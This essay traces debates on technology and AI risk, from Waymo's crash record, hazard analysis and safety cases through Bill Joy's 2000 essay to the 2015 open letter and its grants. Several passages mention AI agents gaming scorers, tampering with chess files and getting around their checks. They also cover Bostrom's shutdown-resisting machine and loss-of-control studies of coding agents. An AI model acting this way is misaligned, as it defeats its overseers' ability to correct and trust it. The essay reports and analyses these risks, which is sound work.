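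The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own count. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind usually reported to the police, and 81% fewer with injuries, than for human drivers. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Many of the remaining crashes are probably not Waymo's fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) looked at 78 serious crashes over seven months and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind.

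In a 2026 reply to a reader of his newsletter, Koopman called Waymo's claims "overstated" and said it would be years before anyone knew the overall effect on safety. Until then, he expects society to demand that robotaxis be judged one incident at a time. "Overstated" is hard to defend for injuries, because the insurers' figure is almost the same as Waymo's. He is right that nobody knows the effect on deaths. He also says Waymo's results do not apply to other companies, and IIHS cannot calculate crash rates for those companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

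The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Impact NYC reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire cars but a significantly higher rate of serious ones, a finding that Miller (2026) rejects. Waymo says there is no good public data for comparing it with taxi drivers. Waymo has also had so few serious crashes that one more or less would change its rate by about a third.

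Waymo's evidence about deaths comes partly from simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about speeding and drunk driving, which cause many deaths and which the software is designed to avoid. It provides little evidence about Koopman's rare cases, because reconstructions of crashes that people caused cannot include those that only a machine-learning system would cause. However, Waymo's real crash record is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of his argument. Its cars may still meet surprises, but they crash less than people do in the cities where they drive.

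Waymo uses an assurance case to show that a new version is safe enough to release, as Koopman would want, and doesn't treat its crash figures as proof of this. But this is weak evidence of his influence, since *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) discusses UL 4600 as one of several publications in the field.

Some people object to gathering the evidence on public roads at all. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes the argument that a drug company cannot skip trial rules by saying that patients would have died of cancer anyway. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that found that releasing cars that drive only slightly better than people would save more lives than waiting for much better ones. Schneier finds the arguments on both sides compelling.

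### Hazard analysis for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose language model has no obvious unit of use comparable to a mile driven. If testers hold 10,000 conversations with one and find nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful conversations could still be 3 in 10,000 by the 3/n rule. That would be 300 a day for a service that handles a million conversations daily. The rule holds only if the testers' questions resemble those of real users.

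In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) say that one reason not to calculate the probability that an AI company loses control of its own systems is that there are no past cases of the worst outcomes to count. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to limit, check, reverse or stop an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary company whose coding agents can alter its software, using public documents from real companies and the laws that apply to them.

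Carlucci and colleagues searched the documents for the person or body responsible for each safety duty. They found nobody named for four duties: setting the policy on access, assessing catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. The documents named someone who could widen a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues caution that real companies may have such people and not mention them. They also question a 30-minute delay in monitoring, because an agent that makes one change a minute could make 30 before anyone noticed a problem with the first, which is Wiener's old worry about slow operators.

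Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, also found that STPA can reveal causes that a less structured analysis may miss. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, names Leveson as the inspiration for bringing lessons from system safety into AI governance.

Language models are harder to analyse than pedestrian detectors, though. An engineer can list most of the ways a brake command might be unsafe, but a coding agent can take thousands of actions. Some agents have also tried to get around the checks on them, which a detector never does. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards. So far, the method has been more useful for finding duties that nobody has been assigned than for predicting what a model will do.

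AI companies have also adopted the assurance case, usually under the name "safety case". In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI researchers have taken the name and left out much of the practice. AI developers typically make their case once a model is finished, arguing that tests have found no dangerous abilities. Aircraft makers argue that a plane is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. For a language model, those decisions might include choosing training methods that limit its ability to help someone build a weapon. One published AI case gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence supports the claim.

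Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Leveson's advice to look for requirements first partly supports both positions, because a case written after training comes too late to supply the requirements, but one begun before training might help find them.

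Leveson has become more critical of older methods. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) writes that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and are based on too narrow a range of causes for accidents. She and her colleagues at MIT have used STPA to study health software, including programs that advise doctors.

Others now use language models to do the hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes one such tool and applies STPA to it. The hazards it identifies include unlogged requests to the model, reports issued with unresolved errors, and doctored system descriptions that steer the analysis. A model may also leave a hazard off its list. An engineer can check for that by making a separate list, preferably before reading the model's.

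## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, 2000

Bill Joy thought people should not build some machines at all, whereas Neumann, Leveson and Koopman looked for ways to make hazardous machines safe enough to use. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He had earlier led the design of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that became the standard in education and research, according to PrincetonInfo's *Manifest Technology*. In April 2000 he warned in a Wired essay, *Why the future doesn’t need us*, that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could wipe out humanity. He called on scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

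### The meeting with Kurzweil

Joy said his worry began at a conference in autumn 1998. He was sitting in the hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Ray Kurzweil, who had invented a reading machine for the blind, joined them. Kurzweil said that technology would advance faster and faster until people became robots or merged with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such robots science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor and took the idea seriously.

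Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book. It quoted a passage about people who let machines make more and more of their decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions become too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning. The scenario differs from Wiener's 1960 warning, in which operators notice too late that a machine has gone wrong, because people might notice in time and still be unable to do without the machine.

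Joy then read the work of Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher. Moravec had written that robots would drive out people in a free market, much as northern mammals drove out South America's marsupials once a land bridge joined the continents. Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, told Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, but this did not reassure Joy.

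### Machines that copy themselves

Joy thought the three technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products could reproduce. "A bomb is blown up only once—but one bot can become many", he wrote. He gave no calculation, but a made-up example shows the force of the point. Suppose a machine weighs a trillionth of a gram and copies itself every hour, and every copy does the same. After 50 hours the machines weigh about a kilogram in total. After 100 hours they weigh:

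2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁻¹² g ≈ 1.27 × 10¹⁸ g

That is more than a trillion tonnes. Someone who found the first kilogram would have about two days to stop the rest.

Joy also worried about who could use these technologies. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected that knowledge alone would be enough to use the new technologies. If ten governments can cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 100,000. If a million people can cause one, each with the same one-in-a-million chance, the chance rises to about 63%, which is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ with n = 1,000,000.

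In genetics, Joy feared an engineered plague, released by an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory. In nanotechnology, he feared "assemblers", tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea in 1986, warned that runaway assemblers could reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. Joy thought the breakthrough needed to build them was quite likely within 20 years.

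Joy expected computers in 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as those of 2000, assuming their power doubled every 18 months (2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million). He thought this would be enough to build a robot as intelligent as a person, and that it would then be only "a small step" to a species of robots that made improved copies of themselves. People might then lose out in competition with the robots, or might merge with them and stop being human in any sense he recognised.

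Joy had designed microprocessors, so he could judge the claim about computing power, although until 1999 he had expected progress to run into physical limits around 2010. The physicist Brosl Hasslacher helped change his mind by telling him that circuits made of single molecules were now practical. Joy relied on Kurzweil and Moravec for the rest, and he didn't explain how anyone would turn a fast computer into an intelligent one. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, attacked this step. In excerpts from his reply posted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, he said that faster chips would not necessarily become smarter, let alone reproduce.

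### What Joy took from software

Joy had spent 20 years trying to make computers as reliable as he wanted, and they were "not nearly there yet". He concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things, so the future was unlikely to go as well as Kurzweil hoped. He also pointed to complex systems outside computing, where a change can spread in unexpected ways. Doctors' overuse of antibiotics led to resistant bacteria, and attempts to wipe out malarial mosquitoes with DDT led to mosquitoes that could survive it.

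Joy's experience with unreliable software supports his conclusion less clearly than he suggested. If engineers cannot get ordinary software to work, they will probably also struggle to build a robot that outcompetes humanity. Joy himself wrote that intelligent machines had always seemed very far off to him because computers were so fragile and so clearly unable to think. But genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can be dangerous even when they are unreliable. If a thousand laboratories each build a faulty replicator, 999 of the replicators may die at once and the last may still spread.

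A defence has to work every time. Joy rejected the idea of protecting people with new technology, and mentioned Reagan's missile shield when he did. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy answered that it might attack the living things it was meant to protect, as a faulty human immune system attacks the body.

Joy wrote that he would have a moral duty to stop working on more reliable software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous, and he could imagine coming to believe that. Parnas and the safety engineers never doubted that better software was worth having.

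### Relinquishment

Joy used the atomic bomb as his example of what could go wrong. Physicists began work on it because they feared Hitler would get one first, but they continued after Germany surrendered, and Joy thought this was mostly because the project had built up momentum. They went ahead with the first test even though they had calculated a three-in-a-million chance that it would destroy the world. (Edward Teller, who did the original calculation, said he later ruled the danger out.) In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Joy concluded that scientists have to decide whether to develop a technology before it exists, because nobody can take an idea back.

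Joy called his remedy relinquishment, which meant not developing technologies that are too dangerous and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His best precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by treaties banning them in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. The precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty but secretly continued a large biological weapons programme.

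Joy admitted that checking compliance would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. Governments had developed those weapons in their own laboratories, and instruments could detect radioactivity, but private companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary customers. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, online and in laboratories, with new protection for companies' secrets. He accepted that people would resist the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

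Joy never said which research should stop. A biologist who wanted to follow his advice could reasonably avoid making a virus more contagious, but might not know whether to keep studying how viruses spread. An AI researcher in 2000 would have had even less guidance, because he objected to the creation of intelligent robots but didn't name any work that would lead to them.

### Kurzweil on the price of stopping

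Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who considered them impossible. But in *Promise and Peril* (2000), he objected to giving up the research. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling new treatments because someone might misuse the same techniques. He also argued that countries and companies that gave up new technology would ruin themselves economically, and that banning a whole field would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with "a monopoly on deadly expertise".

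Kurzweil exaggerated Joy's proposal. Joy had written about "certain" technologies, not all of nanotechnology, although he was vague enough to be read more broadly. Kurzweil himself favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment and supported a proposed rule against building nanomachines that could reproduce in a natural environment. Another safeguard would be to keep the copying instructions on a central computer, from which each machine would have to fetch them. If that computer had stopped sending them after ten hours in the example above, there would have been only 1,024 machines. This would protect well against accidents, but someone who wanted to do harm would leave it out.

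He was also encouraged that computer viruses, which reproduce too, cause damage worth far less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers. He argued that people would respond much more strongly to something deadly. But defences against computer viruses improved because people could suffer many attacks, restore their files and try again, which would not be possible after an engineered plague.

The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, objected that six billion people would not voluntarily give up these technologies, and that forcing them would turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia". Joy had proposed inspections as well as an appeal to conscience, so the objection to force is the more serious one.

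### Brown and Duguid on society's brakes

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had overlooked how people influence the course of technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they recalled that forecasters in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours had greatly slowed nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable until consumers and farmers turned against them.

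A longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), compares Joy with Thomas Malthus, the economist who predicted that population would outgrow food. A population that doubles every 25 years grows 256-fold (2⁸) in 200 years, while a food supply that adds its original amount every 25 years grows only ninefold. The world's population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. Brown and Duguid applied the same reasoning to replicators, which also need the right surroundings. The trillion tonnes of machines in the example above would have run out of material or energy long before the hundredth hour.

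Brown and Duguid's examples show that technology rarely develops in a straight line, but they are less convincing about Joy's worst cases. Companies dropped modified crops because customers would not buy them, but that pressure would not stop a terrorist from releasing a plague. Society also had generations to respond to Malthus, rather than two days. Their better answer was that early replicators would be weak and would survive only in controlled conditions, which would give people time to act. This is plausible for nanomachines, but much less so for viruses, which already survive in the wild.

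Brown and Duguid were confident that robots were no threat. They wrote that robots could not learn "in any significant way", and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's common sense or command of language. They also cited a conference at MIT in 2000, where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people on a scale from zero to five and collectively answered zero. Programs can now learn and hold conversations, so Brown and Duguid's argument about learning is no longer reassuring.

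### Bringsjord on robots

Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher and philosopher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argued in 2008 that Joy's case fails where it concerns AI and robots. He said Joy's reasoning does not show that the future will be dark, though he did not promise a happy one. He added that people should fear what some humans may do with robots rather than the robots themselves.

One idea he criticized was that people could download themselves into machines. He pointed out that Joy, Moravec and Hillis all assumed that a person is ultimately software that can run in different bodies, although nobody had come close to explaining consciousness in those terms. This is a fair objection to Kurzweil's hope of near-immortality, but it barely addresses the fear that robots will outcompete people, because a machine can win a chess game or a contract without being conscious.

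Bringsjord also suggested that 50 years of failure to build a machine with human mental powers should make people doubt that the mind is a computer. He noted that no machine could then talk as well as a sharp toddler. Machines have since passed that test, but he had said his case against Joy did not depend on this argument.

### The effect on nanotechnology policy

The essay appeared just as the US government was starting the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies. In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) counted mentions of nanotechnology in the popular press, which rose from 183 in 1999 to 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They think Joy's essay may have mattered about as much as the new programme, but the counts cannot separate their effects. Kurzweil attributed the attention to Joy's standing and compared it to the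 stir when the financier George Soros criticised capitalism.

Officials had planned from the start to pay for research on nanotechnology's social effects, following the example of the Human Genome Project. In 1999 a presidential advisory committee that Joy co-chaired had also recommended research on computing's social effects, so he may have influenced the policy a little before he published the essay. Over four years the National Science Foundation spent only about $10 million on social research, while total federal spending on nanotechnology was about $2.7 billion.

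The debate left clearer traces in the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which became law in December 2003. It required the federal nanotechnology programme to consider ethical and social concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It also ordered a study of responsible development, to cover self-replicating machines, their release into nature and defences against them. Joy had raised these subjects, but the law does not mention him.

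Bennett and Sarewitz spoke to the congressional staff who drafted the bill. They describe its social provisions as a response to the public debate that began around the time of Joy's essay, and they trace its wording on AI to a House hearing and one representative's concerns. Kurzweil testified at that hearing, and in his *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* he predicted that nanotechnology would bring computers with more capacity than the human brain. Joy probably helped create the interest that led to the hearing, but Congress could have got the idea about AI directly from Kurzweil, as Joy had.

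Congress did not adopt relinquishment. The same law authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council review ordered by the law, recommended that the government sustain its investment.

The essay may have held back one kind of nanotechnology by accident. Leading scientists in the field insisted that Drexler's self-replicating machines were impossible. Bennett and Sarewitz suspect that they were so insistent because Joy's case for stopping some research would be hard to resist if such machines were possible. Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, also speculates that fears like Joy's steered the federal programme away from Drexler's ideas and towards products such as waterproof fabrics and scratch-resistant coatings. If so, scientists gave up the research Joy feared most, even though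 they denied that it was dangerous. But the technical objections alone may have put them off.

### Joy's forecasts since 2000

Pethokoukis does not consider Joy prescient. Nanomachines of the kind Joy described are still science fiction, and Pethokoukis finds gene editing more promising than frightening. No assemblers had been built by 2020, the end of the 20 years Joy allowed for them. An engineered plague remains possible. Nobody has released one, but that is weak evidence against the danger because it would have to happen only once.

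Joy's date for intelligent machines looks much more plausible now than it did to his critics in 2000. AI developers built today's systems by training neural networks on data, a method he did not discuss, and the most capable of these systems are programs in data centres, not robots. Such programs can be copied like any other file, but each copy needs expensive computers to run. His fear of cheap access therefore applies more to the smaller models that anyone can download than to the most powerful ones.

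AI research kept growing after the essay. Fifteen years later, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader complained in *Why the Future Doesn’t Need Us—Revisited* that tens of thousands of scientists and engineers were developing new technologies without much thought for their overall effects. People who later called for a halt to AI development could at least name something to stop, such as training models above a certain size.

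## Musk, Gates, Wozniak and the open letter of 2015

Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak all said in 2014 or 2015 that AI worried them. The main result of their warnings was more research, whereas Bill Joy, who had warned about intelligent machines 14 years earlier, had asked scientists to stop some kinds of research. In January 2015 AI researchers published an open letter listing problems to work on, and Musk gave $10 million to fund the work.

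### What they said and why

In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that would far surpass people in almost every kind of thinking. His best-known example is a machine built to make as many paper clips as possible. It needs metal and energy, and it cannot make paper clips if someone switches it off. A sufficiently clever machine would therefore try to take control of resources and keep people from interfering, even though nobody gave it either goal. Wiener's bottle factory also pursues the wrong goal, but it doesn't resist when its owner finally tries to stop it.

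Musk recommended the book on Twitter in early August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a remark quoted in Android Authority's *$7 million in grants awarded to projects that will stop an AI* (2015). On 24 October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably the biggest threat to human existence. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, wrote that Musk spoke "with unusual force", but Musk's words were more tentative than the headlines. In a longer quotation in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, he introduces the claim with "If I had to guess" and says he is "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some regulatory oversight. He compared AI developers to a man in a story who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned.

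Neither remark included much of an argument. Musk explained his concern more fully in November, in a comment on the website Edge that soon disappeared. He wrote that people without direct contact with groups like DeepMind, a London AI company in which he had invested, had no idea how fast AI was improving. He thought something seriously dangerous might happen within five years, or ten at most. Ten years passed without a disaster on the scale he feared, but he was right that most people underestimated the pace of improvement.

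Journalists usually mention Stephen Hawking alongside Musk, though Hawking was a physicist, not a technologist. He told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Earlier that year he had written an article on AI with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley AI researcher, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. They argued that AI's long-term effect depends on whether anyone can control it at all. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, so the warning also came from within the field.

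Gates joined in on 28 January 2015, the date of Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*. A Reddit user had asked him how great a threat superintelligent machines would be and whether encrypting all internet traffic might help. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* notes that he skipped the part about encryption. Gates said he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned, but he gave no reason for thinking that people would lose control. A few days earlier, Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Gates's company, had said he "fundamentally" did not believe that AI presented any great risks. The two views were closer than The Week's *Bill Gates* suggests in calling them contradictory, because Gates was talking about a time decades away and Horvitz had already signed the open letter.

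For a few months, Wozniak was the most pessimistic of the three. In March 2015 he told the Australian Financial Review that computers would come to think faster than people and get rid of the slow humans so that companies could run more efficiently. By June he was telling an audience in Texas that this might turn out well, because clever machines would look after people as people look after their pets. The technology had not changed in between. His argument was mostly about speed, and Michael Dertouzos had already objected to Joy that a faster chip is not necessarily smarter.

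### Puerto Rico and the letter

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was much less famous than Musk, Gates or Wozniak but had been working on AI risk for longer. He helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Future of Life Institute, which organised a conference on AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for all of it, according to the institute's *Making a Difference* (2016), and 79 people took part.

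The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme, which covers jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI. Musk, Tallinn and Bostrom spoke in a session on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine might design a cleverer machine, which would design a cleverer one still. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission. They later posted slides from Tallinn and Bostrom but none from Musk, so there is no public record of what he told the researchers.

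The letter was published within a week. By 11 January more than 70 researchers had signed it, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. It recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and explains that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It doesn't mention demons or human extinction, and it doesn't call for any work to stop.

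The 2015 open letter was easy to sign. The signatories included the three founders of DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known neural network researchers. Musk and Wozniak signed too, but Gates is not on the published list of prominent names. By the end of the year the letter had more than 8,600 signatures. These are good evidence that AI researchers thought safety was a respectable subject, but they reveal little about how many of them shared Musk's fears.

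Musk announced his $10 million donation on 15 January. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes him as saying that leading AI researchers considered safety important and "I agree with them". By his own account, the researchers' letter led to the donation. Russell had been raising the problem in public since 2013, before any of Musk's warnings, but neither he nor anyone else in the field had $10 million to donate.

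### Verification, validity, security and control

The letter came with a list of research topics, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, drafted by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015). Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Oxford, and Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute. Its acknowledgements name 19 other people, including Horvitz, Thomas Dietterich and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, but not Musk, Gates or Wozniak. Some of the topics are in economics, law and ethics, and the technical ones come under four headings.

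Verification means showing that a system has certain formal properties. The drafters put it as a question, "Did I build the system right?" Their example of success is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers had checked mathematically against its specification. Verifying a learned program is much harder, and one reason is that the statistical guarantees require "prohibitively large sample sizes". A standard result shows how large. If a program can end up in any of H different states after training, and the one it reaches fits all n training examples, then its true error rate is below ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, when

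n ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 binary digits, has H = 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so ln H is about 22 million. To guarantee an error rate below one in a thousand, someone would have to label about 22 billion examples. Even then, the guarantee would hold only for new cases drawn from the same source as the old ones. (Networks usually do much better in practice than this formula promises, but nobody can rely on that as a proof.)

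Validity is the question of whether a system that meets its formal requirements behaves well ("Did I build the right system?"). A proof about a program has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", and either φ or ψ can be wrong. A proof that a robot vacuum cleaner never falls downstairs might assume that its sensor detects every edge. That proof gives no guarantee in a house with a black carpet that the sensor cannot see. Russell and colleagues give an example in which ψ is wrong, a robot that must clean up as much dirt as possible and can also empty its container. If there are 50 grams of dirt on the floor, a robot that cleans it up once scores 50, while one that then dumps the dirt and cleans it up again ten times scores 550.

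Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system. The drafters mention Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed a large part of the internet to data theft in 2014.

The question for control is "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" Short-term control problems include the handover between a self-driving car and its driver. A long-term one, raised by Bostrom, is that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. The drafters call a machine that does not try to avoid this "corrigible", and want research on how to build one.

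The first three headings come from software engineering. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, had used almost the same pair of questions around 1980 to explain the difference between verification and validation, and security had long been a branch of computing. Control comes more from studies of people working with automatic machinery and from the debate about autonomous weapons. The drafters took these ideas from what was already common knowledge in computing, and not obviously from the critics who had made similar points about AI. Their bibliography contains nothing by Parnas, Neumann, Leveson, Koopman or Joy, although the remark that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code could have come from any of the first four.

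The document also covers problems that ordinary software doesn't have. A program that rewrites itself would need to check that its next version was safe. But because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove in the obvious way that an equally powerful one is reliable.

### Where the money went

The Future of Life Institute invited proposals soon after Musk's announcement. CSER (2015) expected most of the money to go to technical research on AI. About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, and on 1 July the institute announced 37 grants worth about $7 million. Musk had capped his contribution to this first round at $6 million, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000.

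The table groups the grants by title, although a few would fit in more than one row. The published grant amounts add up to slightly less than the institute's stated total of $7.1 million.

| Kind of work | Grants | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human values, ethics and oversight in machines | 9 | $1.66 million |
| A research centre at Oxford and Cambridge | 1 | $1.50 million |
| Detecting or withstanding errors | 5 | $0.96 million |
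| Law, economics, strategy and forecasting | 9 | $0.95 million |
| Other technical work, such as explaining decisions | 5 | $0.75 million |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million |
| Formal verification | 3 | $0.34 million |
| Security of machine learning | 1 | $0.10 million |

Formal verification therefore received only about 5% of the money, despite coming first in the list of priorities. One of the three verification projects, led by Alex Aiken of Stanford, aimed to produce programs that update beliefs from evidence, with proofs that the programs obey the laws of probability. The largest grant went to Bostrom, for the centre. The Oxford Martin School expected the grant to make his institute the largest in the world working on machines smarter than people (*£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, 2015).

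Dietterich received $200,000 to study what he called "unknown unknowns", things that a system's designers have not anticipated. An ordinary planning program picks the action with the best average result. His would first rule out actions that might be unsafe, and would ask people for help when it met something strange. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes the project, which seems to address a concern similar to Koopman's about rare cases on the road.

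The programme largely missed deep networks (neural networks with many layers), the technology that later mattered most. Only one of the 37 titles mentions them. GiveWell thought this might be partly because the organisers had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants at leading institutions had withdrawn.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops in the first year and a half. Dewey, who had moved to Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought nine others looked promising and would probably not have happened without the programme. Eight grants went to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and these people would quite likely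 have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers describing their existing work as safety research to get a grant. Dewey's doubts are more convincing because he had helped to write the priorities and run the competition, and so had reason to judge the programme favourably.

The letter also had a traceable effect on government funding. Partly because of it, an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, who then argued for putting similar wording into one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link between the letter and the Pentagon's programme on explainable AI, but had no evidence for it.

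### Objections from AI researchers

Dietterich and Horvitz signed the letter but disliked the publicity around it. In October 2015 they pointed out that most of the prominent people who feared for humanity's survival came from outside computer science. They thought an intelligence explosion conflicted with what researchers knew about the limits of computation. Many problems become exponentially harder as they grow. If each extra item doubles the time a problem takes, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more items, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A machine that makes itself much faster may therefore gain very little.

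This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could improve itself without limit. But the same limits apply to people, who get by with approximate answers, and nothing in the mathematics implies that machines must stop near human ability. Dietterich and Horvitz accepted that machines redesigning themselves might still make significant jumps. They wanted researchers to keep studying loss of control, even if the risk was very small and far off.

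They were more concerned about five nearer-term risks: bugs, cyberattacks, badly worded instructions, confused handovers between people and machines, and economic disruption. For instance, a self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles per hour. They added that a system with access to weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent. The first four risks match the letter's priorities quite closely, so their disagreement was more with Musk, over emphasis, than with the letter.

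In *AI Dangers*, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) rejected the long-term fear more completely. They complained that the media had distorted the letter into "doomsday scenarios", and wrote that most of the case for existential risk rested on "mere logical possibility". They argued that scientists understand climate change and gene editing well enough to estimate the dangers and plan a response, but that AI was too immature for either.

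*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) had tried to meet this objection with a comparison to home insurance. If a $300,000 house has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down each year, the expected annual loss is $300, so a premium of about that size is sensible. The paper argued that the chance of AI surpassing people needed only to be "non-negligible" to justify some research. It also warned against confidence, recalling that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

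Dubhashi and Lappin were right that the comparison with fire insurance does not supply a probability, because insurers can count past fires but there are no superintelligent machines to count. The comparison still supports spending a small amount on precautions. Ten million dollars was very little compared with what companies were already spending on AI, and much of the research would be useful even if machines never became superintelligent. A ban on some kinds of AI would cost far more and would need a better argument than that the risk is not negligible.

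Some of Dubhashi and Lappin's technical reasons are now out of date. They wrote that nearly all recent progress depended on large amounts of labelled data and came in narrow tasks such as recognising images. Language models now learn mostly from unlabelled text, and the same model can write code, translate and prove theorems. Dubhashi and Lappin also said that AI programs did not improve themselves in a loop, which is less true now that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code. They thought the real threat was to jobs. It is too early to check the estimates they cited, that automation could eliminate up to half the jobs in countries like the United States and Sweden within a few decades.

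Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, argued in the same issue of the magazine that people should worry about stupid machines instead. He wrote in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that AI programs are very good at narrow tasks and hopeless outside them, and that the danger is that people will trust them too much. Many real accidents fit this description, but a machine can be both clever and stupid. The agents that tamper with chess files or fool automatic scorers are competent programmers that do not do what their users want.

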